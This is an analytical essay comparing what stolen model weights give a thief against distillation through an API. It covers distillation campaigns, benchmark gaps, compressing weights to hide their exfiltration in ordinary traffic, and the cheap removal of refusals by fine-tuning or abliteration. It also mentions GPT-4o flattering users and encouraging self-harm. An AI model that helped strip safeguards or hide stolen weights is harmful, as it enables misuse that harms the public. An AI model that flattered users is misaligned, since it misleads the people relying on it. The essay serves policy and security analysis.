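# What Stolen Model Weights Give a Thief That Distillation Through an API Does Not

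## Two ways to copy a closed model

A large language model is a program that writes text. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions or more) that training adjusts until the program's output is useful. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell only the answers, so these models are called closed. A rival or an attacker can try to copy a closed model in two ways. The first is distillation, which involves collecting the model's answers to questions and training another model on them. The second is weight theft, which involves obtaining the file that contains the weights.

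American politicians and companies use the word "stealing" for both taking a model's weights and distilling it through an API. They fear that either could help China catch up, but the two methods give the copier rather different things.

### What the developer sells and what it keeps

A model's weights are stored in an ordinary file. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file's size for today's leading models at probably several terabytes, which makes smuggling it out difficult but possible. Anyone with the weights, the code that runs them, and enough computing power can run the model itself.

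The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" might get 0.95, with many thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. This list of probabilities is called the output distribution. The program draws one token from it, adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

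Customers see little of what a closed model computes. Businesses mostly use one through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection over which the customer's software sends a prompt and the developer's servers send back text. The text normally consists of the tokens the model sampled, without the probabilities of the alternatives. Many models also write a long reasoning trace before they answer, which developers commonly hide or summarize.

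According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), developers have near-total visibility over their own APIs, including customers' prompts, account and payment details, network addresses, and patterns of use over time. But when a customer uses Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it.

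### Distillation in four steps

Distillation is older than chatbots, and most uses of it are legitimate. Google researchers developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, to pass the abilities of a large model (the teacher) on to a smaller one (the student). Toner notes that Google still makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, recalls that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that he described this as general practice among AI companies. In the original method, the student often learned from the teacher's whole output distribution, but an outsider with only API access usually gets just the text.

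The outsider begins by choosing prompts, which determine the skills the student model will acquire. A distiller who wants a student that can program, for example, sends programming tasks. Individual prompts look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example that reads like an ordinary analyst's request for help with data. The campaign was recognizable because variations on that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

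The distiller next has to collect the teacher's answers, and the main problem is access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories have bought it from resellers who run large networks of false accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' traffic with that of unrelated customers. This stage produces a large set of prompts, each paired with the teacher's answer.

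Training comes next. The student is seldom a blank. It has usually been through pre-training already, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token across much of the public internet. The distiller now trains it further on the collected pairs. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, the training program adjusts the student's weights θ so as to make this sum as small as possible:

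−Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

In words, the student should give a high probability to each token that the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the answer up to that point. How well this works depends partly on how many answers the distiller has collected and how much computing power is available for training, according to *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers.

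Finally, the distiller tests the student, usually against the teacher and the base model it started from. A convenient measure is the gap recovered, which is the student's score minus the base score, divided by the teacher's score minus the base score. If the base model scores 40 on some test, the teacher 80 and the student 70, the student has recovered 30 of 40 points, or 75% of the gap. The same student may do badly on another test. Distillers also test for tampering. US security agencies have advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and report that Chinese companies run quality checks on the data they collect to catch this.

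### The teacher as author, editor and examiner

Distillers now do more than copy a teacher model's answers. According to CNAS, they can use the teacher to generate synthetic data, meaning whole ranges of invented scenarios and tasks, for any stage of the student's training. They can also use it to clean data they already have, by removing duplicates and junk or finding subtle errors of reasoning.

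A closed model can also grade another model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader decides which attempts succeeded, and training strengthens whatever led to those successes. Simple arithmetic is easy to check, but checking that a program kept all its features when it was translated into another programming language takes a very capable grader, such as a strong closed model. Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria for use in reinforcement learning.

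Grading matters for the comparison with theft because the student model learns from its own attempts, and the teacher model only grades them. A student trained this way may do more than imitate the teacher's text, and the number of answers a distiller collects is a poor measure of how much the student gained from them.

### The distiller has weights too

After distillation, the distiller owns the student model, holds its weights on its own machines, and can run, copy, retrain or publish them without asking anyone.

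A thief can use the stolen model in private, train it for new purposes and remove its refusals, but a distiller can do the same with the student model. The thief's advantage therefore consists of the difference between the original and the student, plus what only access to the original's internals provides, such as its full output distributions and its hidden reasoning. A thief may also obtain a model that the developer has not yet put on sale, which a distiller cannot query.

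The size of that difference depends on the student. Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the senators that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building a model, but not all of them. A thief gets the finished capabilities without the world-class team, the months of research or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars that went into them. Sokhansanj makes a similar distinction in law. The distiller never breaks in to download anything and cannot see inside the model, and the clearest offence is using false accounts rather than learning from the model.

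Still, the student can be very capable. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July and claimed performance competitive with Anthropic's newest releases. US agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. If they are right, anybody with the hardware can now download and run a student of Claude, and other developers can distill from K3.

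### The record so far

There are many accounts of distillation campaigns, but most come from the companies targeted. In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes a letter that OpenAI sent to members of the House China committee, also in February 2026, about continuing distillation attempts by DeepSeek.

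A larger campaign followed. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of having more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts. The exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, at about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

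In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of 20 November, also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

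It seems well established that distillation happens on a large scale, but how much it contributes to the student models is far less clear. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the estimated 6.4 billion tokens used to train DeepSeek's R1 model by imitation, and argues that even a third of the total would exceed that figure by orders of magnitude. But the three companies' shares were unequal, and at Lambert's rate DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's data set.

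Sokhansanj goes too far the other way in suggesting, from the same number, that distillation may contribute little because DeepSeek took the least from Claude and yet builds some of China's best models. The number covers only one teacher, and the agencies also accuse DeepSeek of drawing on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. However, the agencies' list of teachers for R1 and its sister model V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. That entry must either refer only to later versions or be a mistake.

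A clean measurement of distillation's effect would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS concedes that no outside analyst has what this would take. It argues instead that these are competent firms in a cutthroat market and would hardly bother with distillation if it didn't help. That is reasonable, but it is better evidence that distillation is useful than that it is "core". Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was even the primary factor in China's ability to follow closely, and the public evidence does not contradict her.

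There is little documented evidence of weight theft. The thefts Toner lists involved other material. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a Google employee, copied confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips, and was convicted in January 2026. Hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data.

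The nearest recent case concerns Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains models for others. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions by criminals. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's bulletin, lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the data the intruders reached. So weights do leak, although these were not a leading laboratory's finished flagship model. The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state service would have every reason to keep quiet.

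In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published letters asking nine AI companies, among other things, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reports for Reuters that Khanna requested data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, along with details of their defenses (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*).

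Khanna warned that a hostile non-state actor who stole the weights of an advanced model could endanger all of humanity, and that China could instantly wipe out the American lead by stealing them. The first concern is misuse and the second is competition, and there is no reason to expect a thief's advantage over a distiller to matter equally for both.

### Four kinds of access

People can also download open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. According to SiliconANGLE, these models appeal to users because they can run them on their own machines and fine-tune them (train them further) on their own data. Critics object to this same freedom. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that once weights are out, a developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent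 misuse. A downloader therefore has nearly all the freedoms of a thief, but only with a model that its developer chose to release.

| | Customer | Distiller | Downloader of open weights | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in hand | None | The student's | The published model's | The closed original's |
| View of the closed model's output | Text, usually without the full reasoning trace | The same, in bulk | None | Everything the model computes |
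| Safeguards | Trained refusals, filters and account enforcement | The developer's while querying; on the student, whatever it learned or the distiller adds | Trained refusals, as far as the holder leaves them in | Trained refusals, as far as the holder leaves them in |
| Further training | Only what the developer offers | Free, on the student | Free, on the published model | Free, on the original |
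| Access to internals | None | The student's | The published model's | The original's |
| Developer's power to cut off use | Full | Over the querying, not over the student | None in practice | None, short of recovering every copy |

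## The complete model compared with an imitation

A stolen copy does the same arithmetic with the same weights as the original, so it calculates the same output distribution for any prompt. Their answers may still differ, because each picks its tokens at random from that distribution. The distributions match even on prompts that neither the developer nor the thief has tried, so the thief also gets abilities that nobody has discovered yet. The weights don't include some parts of the commercial product, such as search tools and standing instructions, which the thief has to rebuild or do without.

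Distillation offers no such guarantee. A distiller trains the student on answers to a particular collection of prompts, D. With enough sampled answers, this training amounts to making the following quantity as small as possible:

E_{x∼D} KL( p_teacher(· | x) ‖ p_student(· | x) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical. E is the average over the prompts in D. The formula doesn't cover prompts outside D, where the student's behavior depends on its base model and on how well the training generalizes.

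Suppose a distiller trains a student model on 100,000 of the teacher's programming answers. The student will probably get better at programming languages that the prompts never mentioned, and perhaps at mathematics, since both benefit from careful step-by-step work. But if the teacher can also recount the history of a small Baltic port, the programming answers won't contain that history. The student will be able to recount it only if it was in the base model's training data.

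### How much of the gap a student recovers

The gap recovered measures how closely a student matches its teacher on a single test. It is the share of the score difference between the base model and the teacher that the student has closed. A stolen copy recovers 100% on every test, apart from random variation. A student's figure varies from test to test, and it can exceed 100% if the student's other training raises its score above the teacher's.

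White House memorandum NSTM-4, which science adviser Michael Kratsios issued on 23 April 2026, says that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This admission is somewhat more credible because the memorandum was meant to raise the alarm. It accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

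Lebovic (2026) quotes that passage in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* and replies that it was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently. His example is the cybersecurity ability of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. Both claims can be right, because a student that beats its teacher at cybersecurity may still be worse at most other things. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (published in The Straits Times) and also concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

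One project in that review shows how narrow an imitation can be. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters. The Chinese model had no direct way to learn any of o1's abilities that the selected answers did not cover.

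*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has some of the best public numbers. It compares DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with four student models, all made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

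| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, so it would look like a decent copy if judged on MATH alone. The largest student does well on every benchmark but still scores more than nine points below the teacher on GPQA.

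These percentages are shares of the teacher's score, because the comparison omits the base models' scores before distillation, which are needed to calculate how much of the gap between base model and teacher was closed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek student rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples. That rise would close 69% of the gap if the teacher scored 60% on the same test, but 48% if the teacher scored 80%.

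Epoch AI also estimated that, without distillation, a model would need several times more pre-training to reach the same score on GPQA and orders of magnitude more on MATH. Its author found that difference suspicious. Across a broader range of tasks, he guessed that distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold, but called his evidence shoddy. Part of it came from OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distilled from its larger ones. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. One would expect this if distillation passes on a way of working more easily than facts.

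An outside distiller would probably do somewhat worse than the R1 students, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could read all of its reasoning. According to a note in the article, the students also learned from R1's token probabilities, which an API customer seldom sees. This claim seems inconsistent with the data the article describes, 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, which sounds like ordinary training on text.

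### From finished answers to reasoning traces

Early attempts to imitate closed models went much worse. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models competitive with ChatGPT, mostly because the models had learned its style. But they had not learned its factual accuracy, and on tasks that the collected answers barely covered, they closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT.

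Those students learned from finished answers. A reasoning trace also contains the steps leading to the answer, including false starts, and a student can learn to take similar steps on new problems. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert argues that supplying these traces is now distillation's most important use. Developers use around a million prompts with good completions to get a model reasoning at all, and this data would be very hard to train on without the traces. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls data from leading models a fantastic and fairly economical starting point for reasoning, but denies that it is the main cause of Chinese progress.

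After that start, Lambert says, developers generate and filter more data and then polish the model with extensive reinforcement learning. They now get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning than they used to, so he thinks distillation's share is shrinking. He also doubts that closed models contribute much as graders, since grading with the strongest ones is messy and too expensive, and the samples Anthropic reported were few. Two of the leading open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller one often works better.

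Lambert's account conflicts with the American agencies' allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. He thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have affected K3 as a teacher. The agencies may have seen account records that he hasn't, but his objection, which is based on how long it takes to build a model, still needs an answer.

A model trained only to imitate another is also limited by what that model can do. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he said that distillation merely replicates what Claude can already do, so it would help ByteDance close the gap but would hardly help it overtake. A student model can still surpass its teacher in some areas through its own reinforcement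 learning, as may have happened with GLM 5.1, but that gain doesn't come from imitation.

### Why nobody can isolate distillation's share

According to CNAS, outsiders who wanted to train the same Chinese model with and without distilled data would need the developer's baseline model, its private training data and the distilled data, which is spread across several American hosts. Even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also go out of date quickly, because using a closed model to grade problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve probably has a different effect from using it to grade problems that take 10 million.

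The pattern of a model's scores is also weak evidence of whether it was distilled. Chinese models come closer to American ones on technical benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation would produce that pattern if technical skills are easier to extract, but so would a developer's decision to use limited computing power on the skills customers pay for.

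Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected over 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to the Hindustan Times. That is more than ten times the number in its February report, but it doesn't measure what the firms gained. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors.

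### A compressed copy

A thief's copy may be imperfect too. Moving several terabytes out of a monitored data center takes time, which a thief can reduce by compressing the weights (storing them in fewer bits). Developers often run their own models at two- or four-fold compression. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further a thief could compress a model by accepting more damage and then repairing it with additional training. They scored two small open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%.

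| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score | Advantage over random weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | uncompressed | 56.5 | 100% |
| 1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 97% |
| 1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 95% |
| 1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 74% |
| 7B | uncompressed | 70.5 | 100% |
| 7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 88% |
| 7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 78% |
| 7B | 1.5 | 48.5 | 49% |

The last column uses the same calculation as the gap recovered, except that the base is a model with random weights that went through the same repair training. That model did little better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file, not the repair. These percentages can't be compared with those for distillation, where the base is already a working model.

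The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight, roughly a fourteenth of the usual 16. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but its size may not explain the greater loss, because it had 50 million tokens of repair training and the smaller model had a billion.

These scores don't fully support the researchers' claim that models can be compressed 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". They also compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 160-fold while keeping its weights close to the originals, but they did not run full evaluations on it. The small errors in the weights suggest that a thief's compressed copy could still work, but they don't prove it.

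To estimate transfer times, Brown and colleagues imagined a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, or about 3.6 terabytes. Their attacker has already broken into the server but cannot carry out a drive, so the weights have to be hidden in the service's ordinary traffic. Under their assumptions, transferring the full file would take about 118 days from a service that returns text and images, or 3.7 days with 32-fold compression. From a text-only service, it would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days with the same compression.

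Thirty-two-fold compression leaves half a bit per weight, and the smaller model had already lost eight points with slightly more bits than that. The thief doesn't need to compress the weights that much, because at 16-fold compression the transfer from the text-and-image service would take only a little over a week.

Shorter transfers also give the defender less time to notice. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, as the researchers assume, the text-only theft would succeed about 0.2% of the time with the full file and 83% of the time with the compressed one. The detection rate is a guess, and they admit that their model leaves out the possibility that a busier attacker might be easier to catch, so the size of the change is more informative than either percentage.

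A compressed copy of the stolen weights is an approximation of the original, as is a student model trained through the API, but their errors have different causes. A student can lack an ability because the thief never sent prompts that called for it. Compression that works on the weights without using prompts avoids this problem. It may still damage some rare abilities more than others, which a single benchmark would not reveal. A thief who can carry out a drive, or who faces no limit on outgoing data, doesn't need to compress the weights.

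### Models that outsiders cannot query

All of the distillation results above depend on access to the teacher's answers. Developers test and use models internally before releasing them, and they may never release some of them. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or to selected customers, which would make it hard for others to keep up through distillation. A distiller cannot collect any answers from a model that has no outside users. If the model has a few dozen vetted customers, the distiller has to pass as one of them and then send an unusual amount of traffic, which is easier to notice among so few customers.

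A thief who has the weights file can run the model without API access. The intruders at Fireworks AI reached its customers' unfinished weights, so a model can be exposed before it goes on sale. Someone who stole a leading laboratory's unreleased model could use it for their own research while it was still unreleased.

Distillers may still get some of an unreleased model's capabilities later, if its developer uses it to train a cheaper public model and they distill that one. But they would be copying a model that is itself an imitation, and only once the developer chose to release it. Until then, a distilled model could match the best model on sale and still be well behind the one its developer was using internally.

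## Removing the safeguards

The weights are only part of the service a developer sells. A customer who asks Claude for help with a nerve agent must get past three safeguards, only one of which is in the weights.

### What stays behind after a theft

Trained refusal is the safeguard inside the weights. After pre-training, developers train a model on conversations in which an assistant declines dangerous requests, until declining becomes its most probable response to them. The second layer consists of filters, which are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that run on the developer's servers and block prompts and answers that look harmful. The third layer is account enforcement, in which the developer looks for misuse over time and shuts out the people responsible. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".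 CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned and reported the accounts, then used its findings to strengthen its safeguards.

Filters and account enforcement stay with the developer after a theft. The stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, where there is no account to close and no filter unless the thief installs one. Even if a developer publishes filters with a model's weights, it can't make anyone use them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

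System-level safeguards are easy to separate from a model's weights, as a government test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American state institutes that evaluate AI also tested closed American models, with these safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network. A thief's copy would start out with roughly the same lack of safeguards, before any further training.

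Developers rely on all three layers when they decide a closed model is safe enough to sell. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that evaluators can judge a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusal training and monitoring in place, but must judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. The same capability can therefore be acceptable behind an API and too dangerous to publish. Theft puts the weights outside the developer's control, but the developer may have assessed the model only for use under that control.

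The developer also can't repair the stolen copy. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights. A thief would likewise keep the version they stole.

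### Why refusals come off

Stolen weights include the effects of refusal training, but the thief can change the weights. Before refusal training, a model asked for a dangerous recipe might give high probability to the opening words of a helpful answer. The training adjusts the weights until "I can't help with that" gets most of the probability instead. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge of chemistry in place. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, from trillions of tokens of text, and developers have found that knowledge hard to remove.

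Further training can shift those probabilities back. It adjusts the same weights with the same kind of arithmetic the developer used, and it needs far less data than pre-training did because it doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews this research, describes safety behavior installed through fine-tuning as shallow and cheap to reverse for anyone with the weights. Some people skip the training and edit the weights directly, a method called abliteration, from "ablation" and "obliteration".

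Refusals can also weaken by accident. Training a model on harmless data for a specialized job sometimes has this effect, so a thief who only wants a better programming assistant may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests.

### How much removal costs

In an early demonstration in 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues stripped the safety behavior from a commercial model with a handful of harmful examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning, as Adam Hadley, director of the counter-terrorism group Tech Against Terrorism, recalls in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. They used a fine-tuning service sold by the model's developer. A developer that sells fine-tuning can inspect the data customers send and withdraw the service if necessary, but it can do neither against a thief who has the weights. Another group worked directly with the weights of Meta's 70-billion-parameter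 Llama 2 and cut the model's refusal rate to about 1% for less than $200.

Removing safeguards has since become routine. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. According to CBS News, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned more than 8,000 results at the beginning of October 2026. That figure counts files rather than distinct models, and it doesn't measure how well each one works.

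Hadley's group tested two of these stripped models in a pilot study of terrorist misuse, and they complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. Across all 27 models in the pilot, most of which still had their safeguards, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and about a third gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. For many models, then, removing the refusals takes away a safeguard that already failed often. A thief would gain more by removing them from a model that refuses reliably, and Claude was one of the two safest models in the pilot.

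Removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable, so a model that complies with harmful requests isn't necessarily dangerous. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. It also measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and counted only results in which a model lost no more than a tenth of its original score.

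Every model had at least one result above 0.74 within the limit on lost ability. Among ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. When the researchers dropped the limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, one model with 8 billion parameters fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro under one form of tampering. Its answers looked harmful, but it might not have been of much practical use.

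Even training on harmless data had an effect, leaving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after deliberate tampering. Some of the 21 models had never had refusal training, so they provide little evidence about how hard it is to remove.

A stolen flagship model would be far larger than these. In early checks, Hossain and colleagues reached 0.86 on a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.93 on a 70-billion-parameter one, so size gave no visible protection in that range. Hadley cites a July 2026 paper that demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, but he gives no price. He also says that removal gets harder as models get larger, and that at the largest scale it is uncertain and often damages performance.

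The $200 spent on the Llama model is therefore a poor guide to what removing a flagship's refusals would cost, although the cost need not rise in proportion to total size. K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than half as many as that Llama model, so the same amount of training should take less computation. Holding a trillion parameters in memory is the larger expense, but a thief has to pay much of it just to run the model, so removing the refusals may add fairly little.

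Less is known about how much capability the newest models would lose if their safeguards were removed. Hadley wrote in July that it was not publicly known whether these models resist such removal, and that he knew of no major open-weight developer that had published its own test. OpenAI did publish one for gpt-oss, the only case Casper and colleagues knew of. The evidence strongly suggests that a thief could remove a flagship model's refusals, but it isn't enough to estimate precisely how much capability would remain.

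### The student has few safeguards either

Being able to remove safeguards gives a thief no advantage over a distiller whose student model has none. The Frontier Model Forum warned in February 2026 that distilled models stay good at programming but pick up little or none of their teachers' safety training. This is unsurprising, because very few answers to programming questions are refusals. The student's refusals then depend on its base model and on whatever safety training the distiller adds.

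An experiment with political censorship supports the same conclusion. The company CTGT trained a student on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused politically sensitive questions about China or gave answers that favored Beijing. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT has a commercial interest in this result because it sells distilled models. Distillation may also affect political refusals differently from refusals to help with weapons.

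Some Chinese models refuse very little as released. Z.AI, one of the companies that American agencies accuse of distillation, developed GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusals may have been lost in distillation, or Z.AI may have put little effort into training them. Either way, anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 has hardly any safeguards to remove.

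The objection is right that a thief has to remove the model's refusals and a distiller often doesn't. This is the one respect in which the distiller may have less work to do. But the teacher's safeguards also limit what the student can learn. SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. A distiller who sent Claude the same tasks would have paid for refusals, which contain no hacking for the student to imitate. Some prompts would get through, especially with tricks to evade the filters, but distillation needs many answers, and account enforcement targets bulk requests for dangerous material.

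Even so, a distiller can gain some harmful capabilities from a safeguarded model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's permitted answers closed about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted model in hazardous chemistry, though training on harmful answers improved it more. A thief who removes the refusals from the stolen model already has roughly that unrestricted model, minus any ability lost in the removal.

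Kimi K3 shows what the difference could mean in practice. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the test by UK AISI and CAISI, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. But in the simulated company network it reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, K3 had to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the flaws on average.

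Anyone who can run an unguarded model can already get one without stealing it. A thief could gain an unguarded model as capable as the best closed ones. That advantage shrinks whenever somebody publishes a stronger model with weak safeguards, and grows whenever a new closed model is well ahead of the published ones.

### Knowledge the model never had

Refusals fail after a theft because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. A developer could try to keep it out by removing documents on topics such as biological weapons from the pre-training data. If that worked, neither a thief nor a distiller could get the knowledge from the model.

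Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering of pre-training data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The survey by Casper and colleagues, to which O'Brien was also a leading contributor, describes the results. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model and greatly reduced its knowledge of biological threats. The model withstood thousands of steps of further training designed to restore that knowledge (a step is one small update of the weights), whereas safeguards added after pre-training have generally failed within a few hundred.

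Casper and colleagues estimate that even those thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a thief's main difficulty might be finding suitable training material. They say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be. A terrorist cell might struggle to assemble expert material on biological weapons, while a state with its own weapons laboratories probably would not.

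A thief could also give the model the missing information while using it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when they supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. An API provider can watch for this and refuse, but nobody monitors a stolen copy, and the thief can connect it to a search engine. A filtered model may be worse at finding the right paper, since human experts search their field better than beginners do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

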